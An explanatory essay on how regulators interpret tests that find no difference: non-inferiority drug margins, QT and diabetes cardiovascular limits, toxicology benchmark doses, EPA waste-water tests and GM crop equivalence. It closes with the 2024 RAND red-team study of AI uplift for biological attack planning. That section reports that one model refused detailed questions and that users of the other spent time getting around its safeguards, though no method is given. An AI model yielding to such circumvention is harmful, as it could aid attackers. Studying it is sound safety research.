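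Sometimes past trials don't support any margin. Six trials had tested aspirin after a heart attack, and in the largest, more patients died with aspirin than with placebo. The combined risk ratio for death was 0.86, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 1.08. Because the interval includes 1, aspirin may have no effect on deaths, so the FDA concludes that it cannot serve as the control in a non-inferiority trial of deaths after a heart attack.

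### Trials that could not have found a difference

Two drugs can give similar results because both work or because neither does. The ICH's guideline on control groups, completed in 2000 and published by the FDA as *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), calls a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one "assay sensitivity". A superiority trial that lacks assay sensitivity fails, but a non-inferiority trial that lacks it is likely to succeed even if the new drug is ineffective.

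Suppose a standard drug cures 40 percent of patients, against 30 percent who recover without treatment, and the margin is 5 points. Researchers test a useless new drug against it, with 1,000 patients in each group. If the standard drug works as usual, the useless drug has almost no chance of passing. But if the researchers mostly recruit patients with a different illness that neither drug affects, so that 30 percent recover in both groups, the useless drug passes about 68 percent of the time. With 2,000 patients per group it passes about 93 percent of the time, so enlarging the trial, the usual remedy for an inconclusive result, makes the wrong answer more likely.

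E10 allows researchers to argue that a trial without a placebo group had assay sensitivity if they show that similar past trials regularly distinguished effective drugs from ineffective ones, and that they ran the new trial in the same way and to a high standard. The argument fails for conditions such as depression and anxiety, where effective drugs often do no better than placebo even in well-run trials.

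The more direct solution is a trial with three groups, which receive the new drug, a drug known to work, or a placebo. The known drug acts as a positive control. If it beats the placebo, the trial was able to detect an effect of that kind, so a poor result for the new drug is evidence against that drug.

When researchers find the same rate of a side effect with a drug as with placebo, they need to know that the trial would have detected the side effect if the drug had caused it. Under E10, such a trial should ordinarily include another treatment that does cause the side effect. Researchers can sometimes rely instead on evidence that similar trials have detected it.

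### Patients who stop or switch treatment

Trials also lose sensitivity when patients do not take the treatment as planned. Statisticians usually analyse all patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they followed the plan. E9 calls this the full analysis set, though it allows a few justified exclusions, such as patients who never took a dose. The per-protocol set includes only patients who followed the protocol well enough.

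In a superiority trial, the full analysis set is the cautious choice, because patients who stop taking a drug dilute its apparent benefit. In a non-inferiority trial, the same dilution makes it easier for the new drug to pass. Suppose the standard drug cures 60 percent of patients who take it, the new one cures 50 percent, and the margin is 10 points. The new drug is exactly at the margin, so it should pass only 2.5 percent of the time. If 30 percent of patients in each group stop treatment, and 30 percent of those recover anyway, the cure rates become 51 and 44 percent. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 7, and with 1,000 patients per group the new drug passes about 27 percent of the time.

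Restricting the analysis to the per-protocol set removes this dilution but can introduce another error. Patients often leave a trial because the treatment is not helping them. If more of them leave the new drug's group, the patients who remain will make the drug look better than it is. Randomization made the groups comparable at the start, and selecting patients afterwards can undo that. E9 therefore recommends both analyses. If they agree, we can be more confident in the result, unless the per-protocol set leaves out a large share of the patients.

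Morgan (2025), in *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non-Inferiority Trials*, argues that neither analysis set answers the right question, and that the greatest threat to the conclusion is behaviour that happens only because people are in a trial. Morgan recommends estimating what the result would have been without that behaviour, and handling things that also happen in ordinary practice according to the clinical question. This approach defines the aim more precisely, but the estimate depends on assumptions about outcomes that nobody observed.

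None of these analyses can fully repair a badly run trial. E10 notes that a company trying to show that its drug is better has a strong incentive to keep patients on treatment and measure carefully, while a company trying to show that there is no important difference has a weaker one. Random measurement error still makes the second company's claim harder to prove, as it does for a maker of generics, but errors that make the two groups more alike, such as poor adherence or misclassified outcomes, help it by moving the estimated difference towards zero.

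### How standards drift

Non-inferiority trials allow a new drug to be slightly worse than the control. If that drug becomes the control for the next trial, the next drug can be slightly worse again. Statisticians call this gradual decline biocreep, and it could also happen when each AI model is compared with its predecessor.

Suppose the first drug cures 70 percent of patients, 40 percent recover without treatment, and each new drug cures 5 points fewer than the last. With a margin of 10 points and 1,000 patients per group, each new drug has a 60 to 70 percent chance of passing a trial against its predecessor. The sixth successor cures 40 percent, the same as no treatment, even though no trial allowed a loss of more than 10 points. Wider margins allow faster decline, and in the 1990s the FDA accepted margins of up to 20 points for antibiotics when the better drug cured between 70 and 79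 percent of patients.

M1 protects against biocreep if researchers calculate it from evidence that the control beats a placebo or no treatment. The FDA also wants a control whose effect is well defined. A drug that reached the market only through a non-inferiority trial usually has no placebo trials of its own, which makes it a poor control for the next trial. Keeping the original drug as the control avoids this problem, as long as doctors still use it.

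### The 10-millisecond limit for heart rhythm

The FDA's 2016 guidance covers only effectiveness, but a draft guideline from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) also includes the "non-inferiority of risk profiles". When researchers compare a drug's side effects with those of a placebo, there is no earlier benefit to preserve and so no M1. They must instead set the margin by judging how much harm is tolerable.

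One of the most precise rules of this kind concerns heart rhythm. Some drugs delay the heart's electrical recovery after each beat. On an electrocardiogram (ECG), this appears as a longer QT interval, the time from the start of electrical activity in the heart's main chambers to the end of their recovery. A long delay makes torsade de pointes more likely, a rhythm that can cause sudden death. Several drugs left the market because of it. The rhythm is too rare for most trials to count cases, so regulators instead set a limit on the QT interval, corrected for heart rate.

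The FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) gives the ICH's rule for testing whether a drug lengthens the QT interval, which is measured on an ECG. Researchers give healthy volunteers the drug, if possible at well above the normal dose, and compare their QT intervals with those of volunteers on placebo at matched times. They find the time at which the average difference is largest and calculate a one-sided 95 percent upper bound for that difference. If the bound is below 10 milliseconds, the study is negative, meaning that it found no effect of concern.

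The study should also include a positive control, a treatment known to lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds. Regulators' concern begins roughly there, because drugs that lengthen it by an average of about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause torsade de pointes. The control's effect must be significantly above zero, and the study must show that it could detect an effect of about 5 milliseconds. The following invented studies show how the two requirements work together.

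| Drug's largest effect in ms (standard error) | Upper bound | Positive control's effect in ms (lower bound) | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | 6.3 | 9 (5.7) | Negative |
| 3 (5) | 11.2 | 14 (5.8) | Positive, because the estimate is too imprecise |
| 2 (2) | 5.3 | 1 (−2.3) | Cannot count as negative, because the control had no detectable effect |
| 8 (1) | 9.6 | 9 (7.4) | Negative, although the drug clearly has an effect |

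In the study where the control had no detectable effect, the drug's results are excellent, but the volunteers' ECGs would probably have looked the same if the drug had been harmful.

As the last row shows, a drug can pass with an estimated effect of 8 milliseconds if the study is very precise. This is a weakness in the rule, because regulators aim for a limit of about 5 milliseconds, which is what the rule requires when the standard error is 3 milliseconds. A wrong classification has limited consequences, though, because the study determines only how closely researchers must monitor patients' hearts in later trials. A positive result does not mean that the drug causes dangerous heart rhythms.

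Regulators have since relaxed the requirement for a positive control. Under the FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (October 2026), researchers may model how the QT interval changes with the amount of drug in the blood. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the increase must still be below 10 milliseconds at the highest exposure that patients are likely to reach. Researchers can leave out the positive control if they have tested the drug at a high enough multiple of that exposure, commonly double. If they reached that exposure but could not safely go higher, they can rely instead on laboratory and animal studies that show low risk.

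Regulators are reluctant to conclude that a drug has no effect when a standard study is not feasible and there is neither a positive control nor reassuring laboratory evidence. If the interval's upper bound is below 10 milliseconds, they will say only that an average effect as large as 20 milliseconds is unlikely. The same interval supports a weaker claim when nobody has shown that the study could detect the harm.

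### The 1.8 and 1.3 limits for diabetes drugs

For many years the FDA approved drugs for type 2 diabetes because they lowered blood sugar. Companies had collected relatively little evidence on heart attacks and strokes before approval, according to the Pink Sheet's *US FDA Panel Will Reckon With Need For Diabetes Drug CV Risk* (2018). In 2007 the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials of one widely used drug, rosiglitazone. Most of the trials were too small and short to show anything about heart attacks on their own. Together they included 86 heart attacks with the drug and 72 in the somewhat smaller comparison groups, an odds ratio of 1.43 with a 95 percent interval from 1.03 to 1.98. For deaths from cardiovascular causes the ratio was 1.64, with an interval from 0.98 to 2.74.

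The FDA responded in December 2008 with *Diabetes Mellitus*, guidance that set two limits on the risk ratio for major cardiovascular events. Before approval, the upper end of the two-sided 95 percent confidence interval had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. The FDA used the same figures when it reviewed the policy with its advisers in 2018. The estimated ratio also mattered. An estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper end were below 1.8, because the interval would run from about 1.25 to 1.8 and show a real increase in risk.

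The tighter limit is much more expensive to meet. With two equal groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is about 2/√D, where D is the total number of events. For a drug that truly makes no difference to have a 90 percent chance of passing, the trial needs

D = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln(limit))².

This gives about 120 events for a limit of 1.8 and about 610 for a limit of 1.3. If 2 percent of patients have an event each year, 610 events require about 30,000 patient-years, for example 10,000 patients followed for three years. Such a trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

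By October 2018, companies had completed trials of this kind for eight drugs. The table gives the main results for five of these drugs. The outcome was a heart attack, a stroke or death from cardiovascular causes, and the trials of sitagliptin and lixisenatide also counted hospital admissions for unstable angina.

| Drug | Patients | Ratio compared with placebo (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) |
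| Sitagliptin | 14,671 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) |
| Lixisenatide | 6,068 | 1.02 (0.89 to 1.17) |
| Empagliflozin | 7,020 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) |
| Liraglutide | 9,340 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) |

All five are well below the limit of 1.3. The sitagliptin figure comes from the per-protocol set, and the analysis of all randomized patients gave almost the same interval, 0.89 to 1.08. Empagliflozin and liraglutide reduced the risk, which the trials were not required to show. According to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*, none of the trials found an increase in ischemic cardiovascular events (those caused by a blocked blood supply), and the FDA approved empagliflozin and liraglutide for reducing cardiovascular deaths.

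The saxagliptin trial also found a harm that the limit did not cover. In the drug group, 3.5 percent of patients went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 2.8 percent in the control group, a ratio of 1.27 with an interval from 1.07 to 1.51. The drug still met the limit because heart failure was not part of the main outcome. A non-inferiority result applies only to the outcome that the researchers chose, although a large trial gives them a chance to notice other harms.

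In October 2018 the FDA's advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep a requirement to rule out unacceptable cardiovascular risk for all new diabetes drugs. The FDA (2020) nevertheless announced a draft guidance in March 2020 to replace the 2008 rule, and said its recommendations reflected the advisers' discussion of the completed trials. The draft has no fixed limit on the risk ratio. In it, the agency recommends longer and broader testing before approval, with at least 4,000 patient-years on the new drug and a minimum number of older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease.

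Data from 4,000 patient-years would provide much less evidence about heart attacks than the old rule demanded. At a rate of 2 percent a year, there would be about 80 events on the drug and perhaps 160 in total with a control group of equal size. This is enough to test a limit of 1.8 but far too few for 1.3. The case for accepting less evidence is that the FDA already had narrow confidence intervals from tens of thousands of patients, with no sign of the feared increase. That evidence is weaker for a drug that works differently from those already tested, which may be why the vote was so close.

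### Disputes over where margins come from

When the FDA published its draft guidance on non-inferiority trials in 2010, statisticians in the drug industry objected to M2. Their European federation, EFSPI, considered the choice of how much effect to preserve subjective and, in many cases, probably not well understood. It proposed that a new drug should have to meet only M1, because a drug tested against placebo only has to show an effect greater than zero. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that vague and subjective margins were among the industry's central concerns, and that the final version did not redefine M2.

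The FDA agrees that M2 is a matter of judgement. It reasons that these trials have no placebo group because it would be wrong to deny patients the existing drug's benefit, so it would usually also be wrong to approve a replacement that loses most of that benefit. This is a good reason to have an M2, but it does not explain why the figure is so often half of M1. Part of the explanation, according to the FDA, is that requiring a new drug to preserve 60 percent or more of the benefit would make many trials impractically large. The margin therefore reflects the size of trial that companies can afford to run, as well as how much benefit patients can acceptably lose.

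Others may find the margins too generous. If 2 percent of diabetes patients have a major cardiovascular event each year, a ratio of 1.3 means 6 more events per 1,000 patients per year. However, the limit applies to the upper end of the confidence interval, so in a trial with 610 events, the estimate has to be below about 1.11 to pass. A drug with a true ratio of 1.3 would pass only 2.5 percent of the time, but a drug that raises the risk by 10 percent would pass slightly more than half the time. Anyone who considers a 10 percent increase unacceptable needs a tighter limit and a much larger trial.

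The FDA treats a failure to rule out M1 like a failure to beat placebo, because the new drug may not work at all. It is more flexible about M2, and might accept a trial that shows a drug keeps 48 percent of the control's effect when the target was 50 percent. It does not accept a margin that a company chooses after seeing the results, so a company whose trial fails to show that its drug is better cannot then pick a margin and claim non-inferiority.

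## How toxicology and environmental regulation treat tests that find nothing

### What 50 animals can show

Makers of diabetes drugs could rule out small increases in risk because they followed thousands of patients. Toxicologists testing whether a chemical causes cancer usually work with groups of about 50 rats or mice. They dose the animals for most of their lives and then look for tumours. *Guidance Document 116* (2012), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), recommends at least three dose groups and a control group, each with at least 50 animals of each sex.

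Suppose none of the 50 control animals develops a certain tumour, and 5 of the 50 animals on the highest dose do. If the chemical had no effect, the five animals with tumours would be a random draw from all 100. The chance that all five would come from the dosed group is

(50/100) × (49/99) × (48/98) × (47/97) × (46/96) = 0.028,

which is the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test. With four tumours it is 0.059, so five is the smallest number that reaches significance at the 0.05 level. A chemical that gave the tumour to 5 percent of animals would have only about a 10 percent chance of producing a significant result. If it gave the tumour to 10 percent of animals, the chance would be 57 percent, and the test does not reach 80 percent power until the true rate is about 13 percent. Common tumours are harder still. If 10 of the 50 control animals develop the tumour anyway, researchers need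 to see it in 19 of the 50 dosed animals.

If none of the 50 dosed animals has the tumour, the exact calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of 5.8 percent on the tumour risk. Regulators worry about far smaller risks, often closer to one in 100,000 or one in a million. A chemical that gave cancer to one person in 100,000 would cause 3,000 cases in a population of 300 million. To rule out a risk of that size directly, researchers would need to test about 300,000 animals and find no tumours.

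Toxicologists get around this by using high doses. If the risk is proportional to the dose, a chemical that gives cancer to one in 100,000 at everyday exposure would give it to about 10 percent of animals at 10,000 times that exposure, and a test on 50 animals would have a fair chance of detecting it. Finding no tumours also becomes more informative. If none of the 50 animals developed tumours, the upper bound on the risk at the high dose would be 5.8 percent, and dividing that by 10,000 gives an upper bound of about 6 in a million at everyday exposure.

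This reasoning depends on assumptions about untested doses and about differences between species. A UK guidance statement, *Alternatives to the 2 year Bioassay*, describes efforts to replace the two-year test where possible. It notes that animals can respond differently from humans and that the usual test doses are above normal human exposure. The estimated risk at low doses depends heavily on the shape of the curve between high and low doses. Suppose 10 percent of animals develop tumours at some dose. At a thousandth of that dose, the risk is one in 10,000 if it is proportional to dose, but one in 10 million if it is proportional to the square of the dose. Both curves can fit the high-dose data. *EFSA's use of the BMD approach* (Schlatter, 2023) reports that mathematical models of low doses gave answers that differed by orders of magnitude, and that the scientific committee of the European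 Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had serious reservations about them. In 2005 the committee recommended a "margin of exposure" for chemicals that damage DNA and cause cancer. This is the ratio between a dose with a small measurable effect in animals and the dose people receive.

### "Safe" doses that rise as studies shrink

For most other kinds of harm, toxicologists traditionally compared each dose group with the controls and identified the highest dose without evidence of harm, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL). Regulators then set a limit for people by dividing the NOAEL by a safety factor, commonly 100, to allow for differences between species and between individuals.

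A dose can qualify as a NOAEL because the study was too small to detect its effect. EFSA's current guidance, *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022), states that studies with low power tend to give higher NOAELs. In the following invented example, one study has 50 animals per group and the other has 10, but the proportion of animals harmed at each dose is the same in both studies. The p-values compare each group with the controls.

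| Dose (mg per kg of body weight per day) | Harmed animals, large study (p-value) | Harmed animals, small study (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 10 |
| 3 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 | 5 of 50 (0.028) | 1 of 10 (0.50) |
| 30 | 15 of 50 (below 0.001) | 3 of 10 (0.11) |
| 100 | 30 of 50 (below 0.001) | 6 of 10 (0.005) |

The no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) is 3 mg in the large study and 30 mg in the small one. Regulators divide the NOAEL by 100 to set the limit for people, so the small study would lead to a limit ten times as high, even though 30 mg harmed 3 of 10 animals and the true rate of harm at that dose could be as high as 61 percent. A company that wants a high limit therefore has a reason to run a small study. If a study finds no significant effect at any dose, the highest dose tested becomes the NOAEL.

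In practice toxicologists also use judgement, and many would refuse to call 30 mg harmless after seeing the steady rise from 0 to 6 harmed animals in the small study. A test for a trend across all the doses would usually support them because, according to OECD, it generally has more power than comparing one group at a time. But even in ordinary studies the NOAEL is not a dose without effects. For yes-or-no outcomes, according to More and colleagues, the estimated effect at the NOAEL averages close to 10 percent across studies.

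### The benchmark dose

EFSA now prefers a method that starts from the size of the effect. Toxicologists choose a small but relevant change, called the benchmark response, and estimate the dose that would cause it. That dose is the benchmark dose. They then use the lower end of its interval, the BMDL, as the starting point for setting a limit. The two studies in the table show how this works for a benchmark response of 10 percent:

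1. The analyst fits a curve to all the dose groups together. One simple choice, when there is no harm without the chemical, is P = 1 − e^(−βd), where P is the proportion harmed at dose d and β describes how steeply harm rises.
2. The best-fitting value of β is 0.0097. It is the same for both studies because the proportions are the same.
3. The benchmark dose is the value of d at which P equals 0.10. This is −ln(0.9)/β = 0.105/0.0097, or about 10.9 mg.
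4. The analyst finds the steepest curve still compatible with the data, using a one-sided 95 percent bound. For the large study this gives β = 0.0122 and a BMDL of 8.6 mg. For the small study it gives β = 0.0159 and a BMDL of 6.6 mg.

The small study now yields the lower dose, so a company that wants a higher limit has to collect better data. Unlike the NOAEL, the BMDL is also tied to a stated effect size, and at doses below it the effect is probably smaller than 10 percent. A 10 percent effect would not be safe for people, so regulators still divide the BMDL by safety factors.

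EFSA's recommended calculation averages over a standard set of curves, because different curves can fit the same data. It uses a Bayesian analysis that can also draw on earlier studies. More and colleagues warn that with very poor data the interval may be too wide for the BMDL to be a reasonable starting point. They expect the new method to be about as protective as the old one on average. It helps mostly in individual cases, where an unusually weak study no longer leads to a lenient limit for a chemical.

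The two methods suit different experiments. Testing many doses helps to fit a curve well, and More and colleagues want test guidelines to add dose groups without adding animals. But fewer, larger groups are better for detecting whether a chemical causes cancer at all. The OECD guidance cites unpublished calculations in which eight groups of 25 animals had 5 to 22 percent less power to detect a trend than four groups of 50, and it advises against splitting the animals into more groups.

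### Why safety is harder to prove than hazard

The statistician Irwin Bross made the general point in the title of a 1985 *Biometrics* article, *Why Proof of Safety Is Much More Difficult than Proof of Hazard*. For example, if a chemical gives 20 percent of animals a tumour they would not otherwise get, a study with 50 animals per group will detect the effect 98 percent of the time. But to show that a harmless chemical causes the tumour in fewer than 1 percent of animals, researchers need 299 dosed animals, all without tumours.

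The difference comes from the size of the effect each study has to detect. A small study is enough to find a large hazard, but someone who claims safety has to rule out every effect above the margin. If society accepted a tumour rate of 13 percent, 22 animals without a tumour would be enough to show safety.

Safety claims are also broader than claims of harm. One kind of tumour in one species can establish a hazard, but a chemical is safe only if it causes no important harm of any kind. If a study measures 50 independent outcomes and a harmless product has a 95 percent chance of passing an equivalence test on each, it has only about an 8 percent chance of passing all 50.

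### Waste water that counts as toxic until shown otherwise

Many factories and sewage works in the United States have to test whether their waste water harms aquatic life. Laboratories keep small animals such as water fleas or young fish in the waste water, diluted as it would be in the river, and compare their survival, growth or reproduction with those of animals in clean water. A training module from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) describes the traditional analysis, in which the null hypothesis is that the waste water is not toxic. Alpha is 0.05, so non-toxic waste water rarely fails, but the EPA had set no limit on the chance that toxic waste water passes.

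In 2010 the EPA introduced an alternative in the *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document*. The new null hypothesis is that the waste water is toxic, and the discharger needs data strong enough to reject it. The EPA defined "toxic" in advance. In chronic tests, which usually measure growth or reproduction, waste water is toxic if the animals' average result is at least 25 percent below the control average. In acute tests, which measure deaths, the threshold is 20 percent because death is more serious.

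For a chronic test, the laboratory calculates

t = (mean in waste water − 0.75 × mean in clean water) / standard error

and the sample passes if t is above a critical value. Alpha is now the chance of passing a sample that is exactly at the threshold, and beta is the chance of failing an acceptable one. The EPA wanted beta to be no more than 5 percent when the true effect is 10 percent or less. It then used data from more than 2,000 tests, and over a million simulated ones, to find the lowest alpha that each type of test could achieve with a typical laboratory's precision and the minimum number of replicates (separate containers of animals). The result ranges from 0.05 for sea urchin fertilization to 0.20 for water flea reproduction and 0.25 for fish growth.

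The first two rows below come from the EPA's worked examples, which use ten replicates. The other rows are invented and use four replicates for the fish and ten for the water fleas.

| Outcome | Clean water, mean (SD) | Waste water, mean (SD) | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water flea offspring | 33.4 (4.4) | 26.7 (5.4) | Toxic | Toxic (t = 0.82, needs 0.87) |
| Water flea offspring | 33.4 (3.0) | 26.7 (3.3) | Toxic | Not toxic (t = 1.32, needs 0.86) |
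| Fish growth | 0.40 (0.11) | 0.28 (0.11) | Not toxic | Toxic (t = −0.29, needs about 0.7) |
| Water flea offspring | 30.0 (1.5) | 28.5 (1.5) | Toxic | Not toxic (t = 10.1, needs about 0.86) |

In both of the EPA's examples, the animals have 20 percent fewer offspring in the waste water, but only the more precise test can show that the true reduction is below 25 percent. The agency presents the noisier example as the kind of sample that the old test tends to miss. However, an ordinary one-sided t-test on its offspring counts gives a p-value of about 0.004, so the old test would also have failed this sample. The invented fish data are a clearer example of the error. The fish grow 30 percent less in the waste water, but their results vary so much that the old test finds no significant difference and passes the sample.

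Dischargers can improve their chances of passing by paying for more replicates. In another of the EPA's examples, fish grow about 20 percent less in the waste water, and the sample fails with four replicates but passes with six. The laboratory has to choose the number of replicates before the test and cannot add more after a failure.

Moore and Moore (2013) object that the new test presumes every sample is toxic and increases the risk of false failures, particularly when the animals naturally vary a lot. The EPA's own examples partly support this. In one acute test, all 40 fish survive in clean water and 35 of 40 survive in the waste water. With four replicates, the sample fails even though this 12.5 percent reduction is well below the 20 percent threshold. The 5 percent limit on false failures applies only to effects of 10 percent or less and assumes typical laboratory precision.

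But the EPA's rule is lenient by the standards of drug regulation. Waste water exactly at the threshold can pass up to 25 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for a drug at the margin in a non-inferiority trial. With an alpha of 0.05, even the more precise water flea sample would have failed. The EPA reversed the null hypothesis but, to protect careful dischargers, chose error rates that let toxic samples pass more often.

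The new test is optional, and the EPA still considers the old one valid. The agency advises each state to choose one in advance and apply it to all permits. US water programmes currently use both, according to the EPA's *Comparison of Statistical Approaches Applied to the Ceriodaphnia dubia Chronic Toxicity Method*.

### Two tests for genetically modified crops

Companies that want to sell a genetically modified (GM) crop in Europe compare its nutrients and other characteristics with those of a conventional crop that has a similar genetic background. For years they usually tested only for differences. ANSES, the French food safety agency, analysed 17 published articles on feeding studies and found that they also used difference tests and did not address power or equivalence.

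EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on Statistical considerations for the safety evaluation of GMOs* (2010) proposed two tests for each characteristic. A difference test compares the GM crop with its conventional counterpart, and an equivalence test compares it with a set of commercial varieties that people already eat. EFSA adopted both tests in its updated guidance of 2011.

In the opinion, EFSA also recommended estimating the equivalence limits from the natural variation among commercial varieties, since hardly anyone had established limits for crops. Researchers in this field had borrowed a margin of 20 percent from drug regulation, but EFSA saw no reason why it should suit the composition of maize or soya. Companies have to grow the GM crop, its conventional counterpart and at least six commercial varieties in the same experiments, at eight or more sites. The table shows how to read the results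 for an invented nutrient whose level in commercial varieties ranges from 80 to 130 percent of the level in the conventional counterpart. For simplicity, it uses one 90 percent interval for both tests.

| GM crop as a percentage of its counterpart (90% interval) | Difference test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 97 to 109 | No difference shown | Equivalent |
| 104 to 116 | Different | Equivalent |
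| 90 to 135 | No difference shown | Not shown, but more likely than not |
| 120 to 155 | Different | Not shown, and less likely than not |
| 140 to 170 | Different | Not equivalent |

If a crop differs from its counterpart but is equivalent to commercial varieties, the difference is smaller than what farmers ordinarily cause by choosing one variety over another. The crop with the interval from 90 to 135 would have looked reassuring under the old practice, but EFSA says it may need further evaluation.

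With 90 percent intervals, about one difference test in ten gives a false alarm. EFSA accepts this and asks companies to discuss every significant difference.

Limits based on natural variation are easier to defend than a borrowed 20 percent limit, but they do not measure harm. EFSA wants biologists and toxicologists to check that the limits are acceptable. Limits based on only six varieties are also uncertain, and a later EFSA presentation acknowledges that the method treats them as exact. EFSA's formula widens the limits when there are fewer varieties, by roughly 30 percent with 6 instead of 20, so companies have little reason to plant more than the minimum.

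### Choosing which error to risk

A chemical that doubles the rate of a tumour from 10 to 20 percent is a serious hazard. With 50 animals per group and a one-sided alpha of 0.05, researchers would miss it about 60 percent of the time. If they lowered alpha to 0.01, they would miss it about 82 percent of the time. They could make false alarms and misses equally likely, but then each error would have a probability of about 24 percent. Keeping both at 5 percent would take about 275 animals per group. With only 50, researchers have to choose how to balance the two errors, and they cannot make that choice from the data alone. In AI trials, a stricter alpha likewise makes researchers more likely to miss real uplift.

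Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk. Richard Rudner's 1953 paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

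Carl Cranor applied this to toxic chemicals in *Regulating Toxic Substances* (1993), arguing that the conventional alpha of 0.05 may suit research, where a false discovery can mislead other scientists, but that in regulation it favours companies over the people exposed to their products. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to choices scientists make long before the final test. In one of her examples, pathologists who re-examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to dioxin counted different numbers of tumours. Pathologists risk a false alarm if they call an ambiguous slide a tumour, and risk missing a hazard if they do not.

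Others want scientists to stay out of such decisions. Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. *Statistical significance tests* (Cox, 1982) likewise treats the p-value, at least initially, as a measure of evidence and not as a basis for immediate action. EFSA also separates assessing evidence from deciding what to do. Its experts considered the relative harm of approving a crop that is not equivalent and banning one that is, and placed that question outside risk assessment. They also leave the choice of confidence level to risk managers, and say they used the customary levels only for simplicity.

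There is a good practical case for this division. Officials, unlike toxicologists, answer to the public for how much risk it bears. If a scientist reports an estimate and its interval, cautious and permissive regulators can each apply their own margin. The division also makes it harder for scientists to hide a policy preference in a technical choice.

But the division is hard to maintain completely. Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's reply and pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept that the probability is correct, which raises the same question. Douglas's pathologists had to classify each slide before anyone could report an interval. Officials also often need a yes-or-no answer, and the word "safe" already contains a judgement. Mayo (1985) cites an FDA advisory committee that in 1969 designated certain drugs safe because it judged their benefits high enough relative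 to their risks.

Someone has to choose the error rates, so it is better to choose them openly. The EPA's 2005 guidelines on carcinogens, in a passage that the OECD guidance quotes, call the significance level "a policy choice" between the risks of false positives and false negatives. The document for the agency's waste water test gives a 25 percent chance of passing toxic waste water, and anyone who thinks that is too high can argue for a lower figure. Under the old test, the chance depended on how noisy the laboratory's results were.

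## The first AI uplift studies and the dispute over their null results, 2024

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a randomized study of whether AI helps people plan biological attacks. Both compared people who had the internet and a large language model (LLM, the type of AI behind chatbots) with people who had only the internet. Neither study found a statistically significant difference, but neither organization had set a margin in advance for how much uplift would count as negligible, so readers had to work out how much uplift the results ruled out.

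### RAND's twelve teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the attackers. RAND formed 12 teams of three, called cells, and assigned them to four scenarios. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND did not identify the models. Each cell had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write an attack plan, and none did any laboratory work.

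Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for biological and operational feasibility. The main outcome, viability, was the geometric mean of the two scores, so a plan with one high score and one very low score still rated low. Viability averaged 3.52 for the internet-only cells and 3.30 for the cells with an LLM.

RAND published the scores of every cell, which makes it possible to calculate confidence intervals to go with its p-values.

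| Compared with internet only | Difference in points | p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viability, both LLMs | −0.22 | 0.64 | −1.25 to +0.80 |
| Viability, LLM A | +0.12 | 0.87 | −1.8 to +2.0 |
| Viability, LLM B | −0.56 | 0.25 | −1.6 to +0.5 |
| Biological feasibility, both LLMs | −0.75 | 0.37 | −2.6 to +1.1 |
| Operational feasibility, both LLMs | +0.31 | 0.41 | −0.5 to +1.1 |
| Operational feasibility, LLM A | +0.88 | 0.14 | −0.5 to +2.3 |

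The sample size is 12 cells rather than 36 people, because the members of each cell wrote one plan together. Mouton and colleagues say that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, but this is the smallest observed difference that would have been significant. A true effect of that size would have reached significance only about half the time, and the study had 80 percent power only for an effect of about 1.4 points. They also say that a study ten times as large could detect a difference of 0.22, but it would do so only about a third of the time. Detecting that difference with 80 percent power would take roughly 400 cells.

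The confidence interval is more reassuring than the power calculation. The cells with an LLM did slightly worse than those without, so the data rule out an average gain of more than 0.8 points. If RAND had set a margin of 1 point beforehand, the combined result would have met it, but it would have failed a margin of half a point. However, the combined result averages two quite different models. For LLM A alone, the data are compatible with a gain of 2 points, which would raise the average plan's score from about 3.5 to 5.5. On RAND's scale, a score of 3 means "significant flaws" and a score of 6 means "only minor flaws".

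The study's best evidence of low risk is that none of the plans, written with or without an LLM, was good enough to serve as the basis for an effective attack. This evidence doesn't rely on comparing small groups, but it would be weaker if the cells were less capable than real attackers, which Mouton and colleagues concede is possible.

### A model that refuses to answer

Participants' difficulty getting help from the models, as well as the sample size, might explain why RAND found no effect. The chat logs show that LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the internet. Members of one cell said they "defaulted to using Google instead". LLM B refused less often, but its users lost time getting around its safeguards and checking its answers.

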